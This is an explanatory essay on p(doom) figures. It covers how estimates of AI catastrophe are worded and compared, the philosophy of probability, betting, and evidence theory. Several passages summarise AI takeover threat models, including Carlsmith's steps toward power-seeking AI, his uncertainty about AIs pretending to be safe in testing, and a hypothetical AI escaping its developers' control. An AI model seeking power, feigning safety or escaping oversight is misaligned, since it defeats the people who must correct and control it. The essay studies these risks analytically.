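# How subjective estimates of AI catastrophe are elicited, reported and misheard

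## What is a p(doom) figure, and where did the practice come from?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The notation comes from mathematics, where p(x) stands for the probability of x. AI researchers, company executives and technology writers give such figures in interviews and on social media, ranging from practically zero to above 99%. Each figure is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage, because there are no past cases to count. A person with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow would think $3 a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. Probability theorists disagree about what a credence can mean for an event with no precedent.

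Many people first heard of p(doom) figures in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warned on the social network X that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied in support. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

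To compare that number with another, or to argue with it, readers need to know which event it covers, by what deadline, under what conditions and through what causes. They also need to know whether it is an inside view, based on Hubinger's own reasoning, or an all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to other people's opinions. His post gives the event and the deadline, which is more than most such statements include. But ">10%" sets only a lower bound, so it fits both 11% and 90%.

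### What a figure has to specify

Hubinger wrote of AI killing all humans, which is extinction and would not have happened if even a few thousand people survived on a remote island. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that includes extinction but also covers a world in which AI systems permanently hold all power while eight billion people go on living under them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* distinguishes the two by defining takeover as misaligned AIs "seizing effectively all power" and treating the number of deaths as a separate question.

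Forecasting studies that use the term "global catastrophe" define it as the death of more than 10% of people alive within a five-year period, which today would mean more than 800 million people. Humanity could recover from such an event. Thresholds differ between authors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, and gives the 1918 influenza as an example. That pandemic killed 50 to 100 million out of roughly 1.8 billion people, so it would fall well short of the 10% death threshold used in the forecasting studies.

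Confusing these events can hide what people disagree about. A commenter on Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gave an imagined conversation as an example. Alice puts her p(doom) at 90% and Bob puts his at 5%. Both think it very likely that humans will lose power to AI, and neither is much worried that AI will kill everyone. Their figures differ because only Alice counts the loss of power as doom. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is over whether AI is worth that loss.

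The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) avoids the problem in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* by specifying at the outset that he means only the probability of extinction by AI. This definition lets him calculate that if mathematicians could lower that probability by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The same calculation would not work for a p(doom) that includes outcomes in which most people live.

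Readers could easily have taken the three posts for one claim, although their deadlines differed. Coxon wrote that AI could kill us all "by the end of the decade". Hubinger called him correct but gave a figure for the next ten years, which run to 2036. At least one commentary, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), turned that period into "by 2030". Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote of "the next few years" and widened the event to extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

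A p(doom) figure depends heavily on its deadline. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century. According to King, people use p(doom) for periods of five to ten years and of up to 200 years, and the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently uses it with no deadline.

A conditional probability is the probability of an event assuming that something else happens. Suppose a person gives a 40% chance that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, by 2040, and a 25% chance that it causes extinction if it is built by then. If no lesser AI could cause extinction, her overall probability of extinction by this route is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. She could honestly quote either 25% or 10% as her p(doom).

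Hubinger did not say which kind of figure his 10% was. Gaydio reports that he considered the risk from present models low and worried about superintelligence arising from AI that builds smarter versions of itself. His figure presumably includes the chance that such superintelligence does not arise within the decade. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, was more explicit that week. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting a permanent loss of control "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". The quoted statement depends on two assumptions and gives no probability for either.

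People who give a p(doom) figure may be counting different causes. AI might kill people on its own initiative, or it might help a terrorist group design a virus. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe out humanity, so his readers cannot tell whether his figure includes the terrorist case. Some people also include causes that have nothing to do with AI. Another of King's commenters asked what single figure someone should give if they saw a hypothetical 5% chance that AI directly causes doom and a 50% chance that humans cause it, with or without AI. Depending on the causes counted, the answer could be 5%, or it could be above 50%. King agreed that this was another source of misunderstanding, since a listener could mistake a person's fear of bioterrorism for a fear of AI.

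A person's p(doom) figure can depend heavily on whether they allow for other people's opinions. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, gave his own impression of the risk as above 50%, but put it at 10 to 20% after allowing for the opinions of others. Both figures were honest reports of what he thought at the time. Hubinger's "I personally think" suggests an inside view, one that doesn't adjust for others' opinions, though people also use the phrase to make clear that they are not speaking for their employer.

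### From a forum comment to general news

People usually credit the term to Tim Tyler, a programmer, who used it in a comment of 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning whose members took an early interest in AI risk. The comment does not mention AI, and its purpose was nearly the opposite of the term's purpose today. Tyler wondered why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated", and suggested that the people who raised alarms might be seeking attention. One of his examples was the astronomer Martin Rees, whose book *Our Final Century* gave a probability of 0.5.

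Tyler's comment is the earliest known use of the term, but it may not be the first. Tyler did not define p(doom), and anyone who knew the notation could have written it independently. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes it as an inside joke in the late 2000s among rationalists, the name the community around LessWrong uses for itself. Tyler's comment fits that date, but it reads as a complaint rather than a joke.

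As the reference to Rees shows, people were putting numbers on the end of the world before the term p(doom) existed. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (*Nature*, 2005) put the rate of Earth-destroying catastrophes of external origin at no more than one per billion years, with 99.9% confidence, or at most one chance in a hundred million per decade. This limit does not cover dangers that humans create, so it does not conflict with Hubinger's figure. It does, however, specify the event, its causes and the unit of time.

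People have been asking researchers to put a number on AI risk since at least 2011. The reading list *'x-risk' directory* records a series of interviews on AI risk that Alexander Kruel conducted between 2011 and 2013. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a range of about 5 to 50% in a 2011 question-and-answer post on LessWrong.

For more than a decade, p(doom) remained shorthand among forum members and AI researchers. Then in 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks, and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, began warning of them too. By July, broadcasters and business magazines were explaining the term to their audiences.

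The events of September 2026 brought p(doom) to a much wider audience. Fortune (2026) compared view counts for several resignation posts by safety researchers. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew roughly 1 million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, although Fortune found nothing obviously new in the argument. General news outlets again had to explain the term, and Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explained that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. In Britain, the politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. By October the economist and columnist Tim Harford was calling p(doom) "suddenly mainstream". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford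 (2026) describes it as a made-up number that lets people avoid keeping track of a complicated question.

### Estimates by well-known people

The table lists some of the most widely circulated estimates, with the speakers' own words for the event or the figure. "Missing" marks an element absent from the speaker's statement. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, is a prominent sceptic.

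| Person and date | Figure and words | Event | Deadline | Conditions | Causes | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026, in Axios | ">10% within the next decade" | Extinction | 2036 | Missing | AI; route missing | Unclear |
| Geoffrey Hinton, undated in *The Problem* | "10% chance these things will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years" | Extinction | 20 years | Missing | AI; route missing | Missing |
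| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024, in *The Problem* | "more than 50%, of the existential threat" | Undefined | Missing | Missing | Missing | Inside view |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025, in Axios | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Undefined | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Yoshua Bengio, July 2023 | "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic" | Undefined | Missing | None; includes the chance that AI reaches human level | AI itself, or people using it | Missing |
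| Paul Christiano, April 2023 | About 50% that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future within 10 years of building powerful AI" | Any irreversible failure | 10 years after powerful AI | Powerful AI exists | Any | Missing |
| Yann LeCun, quoted September 2026, in Scribner | No number: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Undefined | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Ranking these people by their numbers would be misleading. Amodei's 25% is higher than Hubinger's lower limit of 10%, but Amodei's event could include disasters that nearly everyone survives, so he may well think extinction less likely than Hubinger does. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%. His 50%, which sounds like the gloomiest forecast after Hinton's, covers every way of spoiling the future for good. Other well-known figures are even harder to interpret. Scribner reports 99.99%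 for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and around 20% for Elon Musk, without quoting how either man worded his estimate.

### Summarising many figures, and judging them

Survey organisers usually report the median or mean of the estimates they collect. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked by size, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5%, but the single high answer raises the mean to 20%, four times the median. Estimates of AI catastrophe are often skewed this way, so a headline that gives an "average" without saying which kind can mislead readers by a wide margin.

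The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often such events happen. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about twenty of them. A single forecast cannot show good or bad calibration, unless the forecaster said 0% or 100% and was wrong. A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. One might be a retired accountant with no training in AI who has answered hundreds of questions about elections, wars and prices over several years and scored far better than most other participants.

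The Cosmos Institute contrasts p(doom) figures with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out from parish death records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but no one has such records for human extinction. In August 2026, Hinton put the risk at 10 to 20% on CNN and said that anybody who estimates probabilities like that is "really just making a wild guess".

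## What can the probability of an unprecedented event mean?

Hinton calls estimates like his own wild guesses, but it is much less clear what he is guessing at than when someone guesses how many coins are in a jar. The jar holds a definite number, so that guess is either right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about what a probability is, and "there is a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" means something different on each account. It could describe how often such catastrophes happen, a physical tendency in the world, or the speaker's own confidence.

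### Frequencies and tendencies

On the frequency account, a probability is the share of similar cases in which the event happens. A 10% chance of rain tomorrow means that it rains on one in ten days like tomorrow. The sentence about AI would then mean that one in ten civilisations that build advanced AI suffer a catastrophe. We know of only one civilisation that is trying to build it, so the share will turn out to be either 0% or 100%, and the 10% figure will be false either way. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, illustrates this "problem of the single case" with a coin tossed exactly once, whose frequency of heads is 0 or 1 even if the coin is fair.

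The mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability only for endless sequences of trials. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", when applied to a single person, has "no meaning at all for us". By his standard, a probability of AI catastrophe is also meaningless.

A frequentist could base the probability on a wider class of events that have already happened, but AI fits several such classes. Hájek illustrates the problem with his own chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and each of these groups has its own survival rate. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a case from a 2024 study by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, which brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. The worried group was swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving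 less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

Suppose, for illustration, that three in ten encounters between a more and a less intelligent species ended in extinction, and that none of fifty major technologies has wiped out humanity. AI belongs to both classes, so its frequency of catastrophe is 30% or 0%, depending on which class we use. Counting cannot settle which class matters more. People have to judge which class AI resembles more closely, and they disagree.

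The propensity account treats a probability as a physical tendency. The philosopher Karl Popper developed it to make sense of statements in physics such as "the probability that this radium atom decays in 1600 years is 1/2". Some versions of the theory apply only to conditions that can recur many times, so they face the same difficulty as frequencies. Other versions allow a single situation to have a tendency of a certain strength. The sentence about AI would then describe the world as it is now, with its laboratories, chips and governments, and it could be true even if everyone believed the chance was 50%. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that nobody can test such a claim.

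Interpreting the probability as a physical tendency also fits poorly with what many people mean. A researcher might think that the present way of training AI is either almost harmless or almost certainly fatal, depending on facts that nobody has discovered yet, and give the fatal case 10%. She thinks the physical tendency towards catastrophe is close to either 0 or 1, so her 10% describes her uncertainty about which it is.

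### Degrees of belief

The remaining account treats a probability as a credence. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed it between the world wars, and Leonard Savage extended it in 1954. De Finetti defined a person's credence by the price she considers fair for a ticket that pays out if the event happens. If she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket for $10 that pays $100 in an AI catastrophe, her credence is 10%.

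On this account, the sentence about AI reports the speaker's state of mind. A colleague who says 1% does not contradict her, any more than someone who dislikes coffee contradicts someone who likes it. Yet people argue about p(doom) as though one of them were mistaken. They may mean evidential probability, which is how strongly the available evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends this idea but offers no procedure for calculating the number. Ramsey doubted that such relations between evidence and claims existed, because he could not perceive them and other people disagreed about them.

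Credences still have to be consistent with one another, and the usual argument for this involves a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person with a credence of 0.51 that a statement is true and 0.51 that it is false. He would pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so he has spent $1.02 to get $1.

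People who give several p(doom) figures can make the same mistake in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose a man puts the probability of extinction at 4%, of a permanent loss of control with survivors at 6%, and of existential catastrophe, which covers both, at only 8%. A bookmaker sells him a ticket on extinction for $4 and a ticket on loss of control for $6, and buys a ticket on existential catastrophe from him for $8. Each ticket pays $100 if its event happens. The bookmaker is now $2 ahead, and he keeps the $2 if either disaster happens, because each man then owes the other $100.

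A person whose credences obey the rules of probability is safe from such a trap. This is a weak requirement, because credences of 10% for catastrophe and 90% against satisfy it, and so do 99% and 1%.

Ramsey and Savage showed how to recover credences from choices in general, without any tickets. Suppose a minister values a future with all the benefits of rapid AI development at 100, a catastrophe at 0, and a safe but slower future at 90. If she is indifferent between slowing down and continuing rapid development, her credence that continuing would lead to catastrophe is (100 − 90) / (100 − 0), or 10%. Her values come from her choices among gambles on events she does not otherwise care about, such as coin tosses. But few people know their preferences about the end of the world well enough to supply such numbers.

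### Betting on extinction

The bookmaker in the example can use his $2 only if he survives. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. He could not have collected the money, so we can infer little about his beliefs from the amount he bet.

Bets about AI work better on outcomes that both sides expect to survive, such as economic growth, because the winner can collect. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted US output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the odds are four to one, so MacAskill's side breaks even if the probability of such growth is 60/300, or 20%.

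In a bet on extinction, the optimist has to pay first. Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks fears of AI extinction are fanciful, announced such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if uncontrolled AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan would also win if someone deliberately used an AI under their control to destroy the world. The bet therefore covers a much narrower event than most p(doom) figures.

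Let p be the probability that Yudkowsky will not have to repay. Ignoring interest, he receives $100 for certain and expects to repay $200 × (1 − p), so he breaks even when p is 50%. On this reckoning, their acceptance of the bet implies that Yudkowsky puts p above 50% and Caplan puts it below, but not how far above or below.

Most people, however, would rather have $100 now than $100 in thirteen years, even if the world were certain to survive. If Yudkowsky discounts future money at a rate d a year for reasons other than doom, the break-even point becomes

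p = 1 − (1 + d)¹³ / 2.

The credence in doom he needed to accept the bet falls from 50% to about 35% at a discount rate of 2% a year, to about 17% at 4%, and to roughly zero at 5.5%. A reader who does not know his discount rate cannot tell whether he needed a high credence.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from an ordinary loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Yudkowsky would owe nothing if everyone died, whether he got $100 from a bank or from Caplan. The sensible choice between them therefore depends only on which repayment is smaller if the world survives, and not on p. Caplan made the same point from the lender's side. He could have doubled his money by 2030 without betting if he had earned 5.5% a year above inflation, so he regarded the deal as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below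 5.5%".

Other things also affected the price. Yudkowsky said he had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one on a Go match and one on the 2016 US election, while Caplan had won all of his. He wanted Caplan's winning streak to favor human survival, and he warned that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". Commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky might default, or that both men might forget the bet. The publicity was probably worth more to Yudkowsky than $100.

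In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes a second bet with the same deadline. He paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Ignoring interest, the bet again breaks even at a p(doom) of 50%, but Colbourn has less than four years to use the money. As a loan, the bet costs him at least 19% a year above inflation. Whatever his p(doom), he would have done better to borrow from almost any bank that would lend to him.

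Caplan adds that AI doomers who take their own view seriously should be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is 90% confident of extinction by 2030, but a weak one to someone with Hubinger's lower limit of 10% within a decade. That person still expects a 90% chance of having to repay, and the chance of not having to repay makes a ten-year loan cheaper by only about one percentage point a year.

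Philosophers who want to keep the betting definition can say that a credence is the price a person would consider fair for a bet, whether or not she ever makes one. This gives the 10% a meaning even for extinction, since no one has to collect. But observers must then rely on her own report of that price. Rules for scoring forecasts, which reward accuracy with points instead of winnings, have the same problem as actual bets, because no one would survive extinction to score the forecast.

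### Ranges in place of single numbers

A separate complaint is that a single number hides how little the speaker knows. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. By his definitions, a government wondering what superintelligence would do faces uncertainty, unlike a casino, whose risks can be measured.

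The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. You have watched a hundred tosses of the first, and about half came up heads. You know nothing about the second. A credence of 0.5 in heads seems reasonable for both, despite the difference in evidence. Philosophers who favour imprecise credences would represent your belief about the first coin by 0.5 and about the second by the whole range from 0 to 1.

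Experiments suggest that many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, people bet on the color of a marble drawn from an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many would rather bet on red than on blue, as if red were more likely, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", as if red were less likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. A range does, because the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3 and these people avoid bets with unknown odds. Some later experiments found this pattern less common than psychologists had assumed. People may also choose this way because they suspect that whoever offers the bet knows something they don't.

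Someone with an imprecise credence in AI catastrophe holds a range of probabilities, perhaps every value from 1% to 40%, and updates each one when new evidence arrives. They might pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe occurs, sell one for no less than $40, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Someone with a single credence of 10% would trade at any price, buying at $10 or less and selling at $10 or more.

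### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed in May 2026 that experts report how strong the evidence is for and against. He illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Belief, in this technical sense, counts only the evidence in favour. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against, so the two blank sides reduce the Plausibility of a star to 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents your ignorance of the three sides you have not seen.

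Lohn represents a state of knowledge about an event as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). He calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out I. Two experts can therefore mean very different things by the same p(doom), because one may be much less certain than the other.

| | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility (C + I) | Probability, C / (C + N) |
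|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die showing a star | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mostly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Two experts might both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 25%. The first has all the relevant evidence, and three quarters of it points to safety. The second has almost no evidence either way and can rule out almost nothing. A minister who hears both estimates would not know that the second reflects a gap in research rather than a risk.

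Lohn also uses the method to reinterpret the 2024 study. He puts the sceptical group's estimate at 0.001 and the worried group's at 0.25, a 250-fold difference, but both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. If the sceptics' figures were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], the groups would have agreed about the case for catastrophe and differed only over the case against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the participants for these figures.

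But the probabilities in the table depend on Lohn's formula, which divides the unknown part in the same proportions as the known part, as if the hidden sides of the die resembled the visible ones. Dividing the unknown part equally between catastrophe and safety would raise the mostly ignorant expert's probability from 0.25 to 0.499. The formula also works poorly when all the evidence points one way. Lohn suggests that some experts who say "25%" may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], with some evidence for catastrophe and none against, and the formula would give these experts a probability of 1.

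Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against, which requires none of this arithmetic. Intelligence agencies do something similar when they state their confidence in a judgement separately from its likelihood. Lohn concedes that the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

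### Combining two experts' evidence

Belief and Plausibility come from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory includes a rule for combining independent sources, whose results depend heavily on how an analyst interprets each source. Lohn gives the example of two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If an analyst treats the rest of each expert's opinion as ignorance, the rule multiplies 0.85 by 0.8 and assigns the result, 0.68, to ignorance. The remaining 0.32 is the combined Belief in catastrophe, which is higher than either expert's own.

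If the rest of the weight in each opinion goes instead to there being no catastrophe, the two opinions agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03. They agree on safety with a weight of 0.68 and contradict each other with the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and scales up what is left, which gives a Belief of 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. Ronald Yager's rival rule treats the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. The same statements, "15%" and "20%", have now produced combined Beliefs of 0.32, 0.042 and 0.03.

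Dempster's rule discards contradictions, which can lead to strange conclusions. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whose 1986 critique *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* Lohn cites, objected with an example of two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and the other is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion. Each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Under Dempster's rule, the tumour becomes certain because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor rules out.

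The same could happen with forecasts about AI. Suppose one expert gives 99% to AI progress stalling, another gives 99% to a superintelligence that serves people well, and both give 1% to an AI takeover. Dempster's rule would combine these forecasts into a 100% probability of takeover, even though both experts think it very unlikely. This happens largely because each expert gives zero probability to the other's favoured outcome. If each moved one percentage point from their own favoured outcome to the other's, the combined probability of takeover would drop to about 0.5%. Opinions about AI are rough enough that a rule this sensitive to small changes is hard to trust with them.

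Researchers still disagree about whether the odd results come from the rule or from how people use it. A software tutorial, *Zadeh Example*, keeps Dempster's rule but models the doctors' evidence differently, and gets a realistic diagnosis. Dezert, Tchamova and Han built an electronic circuit to combine two such sources, and report that its output contradicted the rule. Their result is unlikely to persuade the rule's defenders, because a circuit implements only one way of combining sources. Lohn himself acknowledges that the variety of rules and their odd results are an important shortcoming. Dempster's rule also assumes that sources are independent, but experts on AI risk have mostly read the same papers.

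### Does a decision need one number?

Many Bayesians, who model rational belief as a single set of probabilities, reply that this extra structure doesn't help when someone has to act. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) argues this with two bets offered one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5.

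A person with a single credence will always take at least one of the two bets, because A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. If someone's credence is instead a range from 10% to 80%, each bet is worth taking at some points in the range and not at others, so it seems permissible to take or refuse either one. She may therefore refuse both and give up a certain $5, which Elga thinks no rational person would do. She could avoid this by always betting as if her credence were 45%, the midpoint of her range. But then she would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and the range would make no difference to anything she did.

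Isaac Levi, a leading advocate of imprecise credences, accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue against Elga that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

Elga's argument also leaves open how precise a number most decisions require. Suppose a government can pay 5 units for a precaution that would certainly prevent a loss of 100. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 5%. An adviser whose range is 10% to 40% can recommend it without choosing a number. If her range is 1% to 40%, she has to judge whether the chance is above 5%, but she still doesn't need an exact figure.

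A Bayesian can also express ignorance while still giving a single probability, by saying how much new evidence would change it. Under a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for repeated events, if you know nothing about a coin, seeing one head raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 0.5 to about 0.67. If the coin has already landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, one more head raises the probability only to about 0.505. Two people who both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% could differ in the same way. After a single report of an AI system escaping its developers' control, one might go to 30% while the other would barely change their estimate.

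## How does one person arrive at a number?

The simplest way to reach a p(doom) figure is to go by an overall impression. Geoffrey Hinton described doing this in The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), a podcast interview. Yann LeCun expects humans to stay in control of whatever they build, while Eliezer Yudkowsky is confident that superintelligence would wipe everyone out. Hinton considers both extreme and would bet on something in between, but said he did not know where. He called the 10 to 20% he often quotes "just gut", based on the thought that people are still the ones making these systems and are "pretty ingenious".

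This method leaves no steps for anyone else to check. A listener who thinks 10 to 20% is too high cannot tell whether Hinton expects superintelligence sooner than she does or has less faith in human ingenuity.

### Comparing AI with other dangers

Some people start from a danger they have already thought about. Timothy Gowers had long worried more about climate change than about AI. He knew that many very intelligent people disagreed, and that he had thought much less about AI. Part of him had resisted looking into it. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

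Gowers sorts arguments about AI catastrophe into layers. The first contains the objections a newcomer thinks of, the second the usual replies, the third the answers to those replies, and so on. He thinks his own objections were mostly in the first layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky. His main argument started from the idea that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us. The recording never appeared, and Gowers thinks this was probably because he had said little that interested Yudkowsky.

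He looked more closely at the risk in 2026, after the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety. By October he was taking it more seriously but called himself "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position. Comparing AI with climate change had helped him decide which danger to worry about more, but it could not have given him a probability. LeCun's remark that an AI catastrophe is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust has the same limitation, because it can't be turned into a number without a probability for nuclear war.

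A person can get a number by starting from a known rate. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of about 1 in 100,000 per decade. The commenter's own guess for humans was lower, about 1 in 10 million, or a millionth of Evan Hubinger's lower limit of 10%. But none of those species built a machine more intelligent than itself, so the rate is useful only to someone who already thinks AI makes little difference.

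### Carlsmith's six steps

Another method is to break the catastrophe into steps and judge how likely each one is. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity permanently, against our intentions, by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it.

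Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier steps. The last column multiplies the probabilities so far.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
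| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

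At step 2, Carlsmith allowed a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems could do most of the work, leaving little reason to build AI that plans and understands power. He found step 3 the hardest to think about. Training methods that reward good behaviour might not give a system good objectives, but testing could expose many of the failures, and he was unsure how often an AI would successfully pretend to be safe.

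A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid it, and smaller accidents would probably have warned them. Carlsmith still gave step 4 a probability of 65%, because he expected the least careful developers to go ahead and others to feel pressure to follow. At step 5 he thought the world might still recover, since a trillion dollars of damage is far less severe than the loss of all human power.

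The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit all six steps. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of step 2. His total also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that obeys them.

Modest changes to the steps change the answer a lot. Raising every probability by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives

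0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 0.127,

or about 13%. Lowering every one by ten points gives about 1.6%. Few people could say whether their credence in step 3 is 40% or 50%, yet differences of that size, repeated across the steps, separate a risk of 1 in 60 from one of 1 in 8. When Carlsmith tried low and high values of his own, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and simulations that sampled from such ranges narrowed it only somewhat. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on what he happened to be thinking about.

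In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He revised only the total, so readers cannot tell which steps he had come to think more likely. Fairly small shifts would have been enough. Treating the first step as certain and leaving the others unchanged gives 7.9%.

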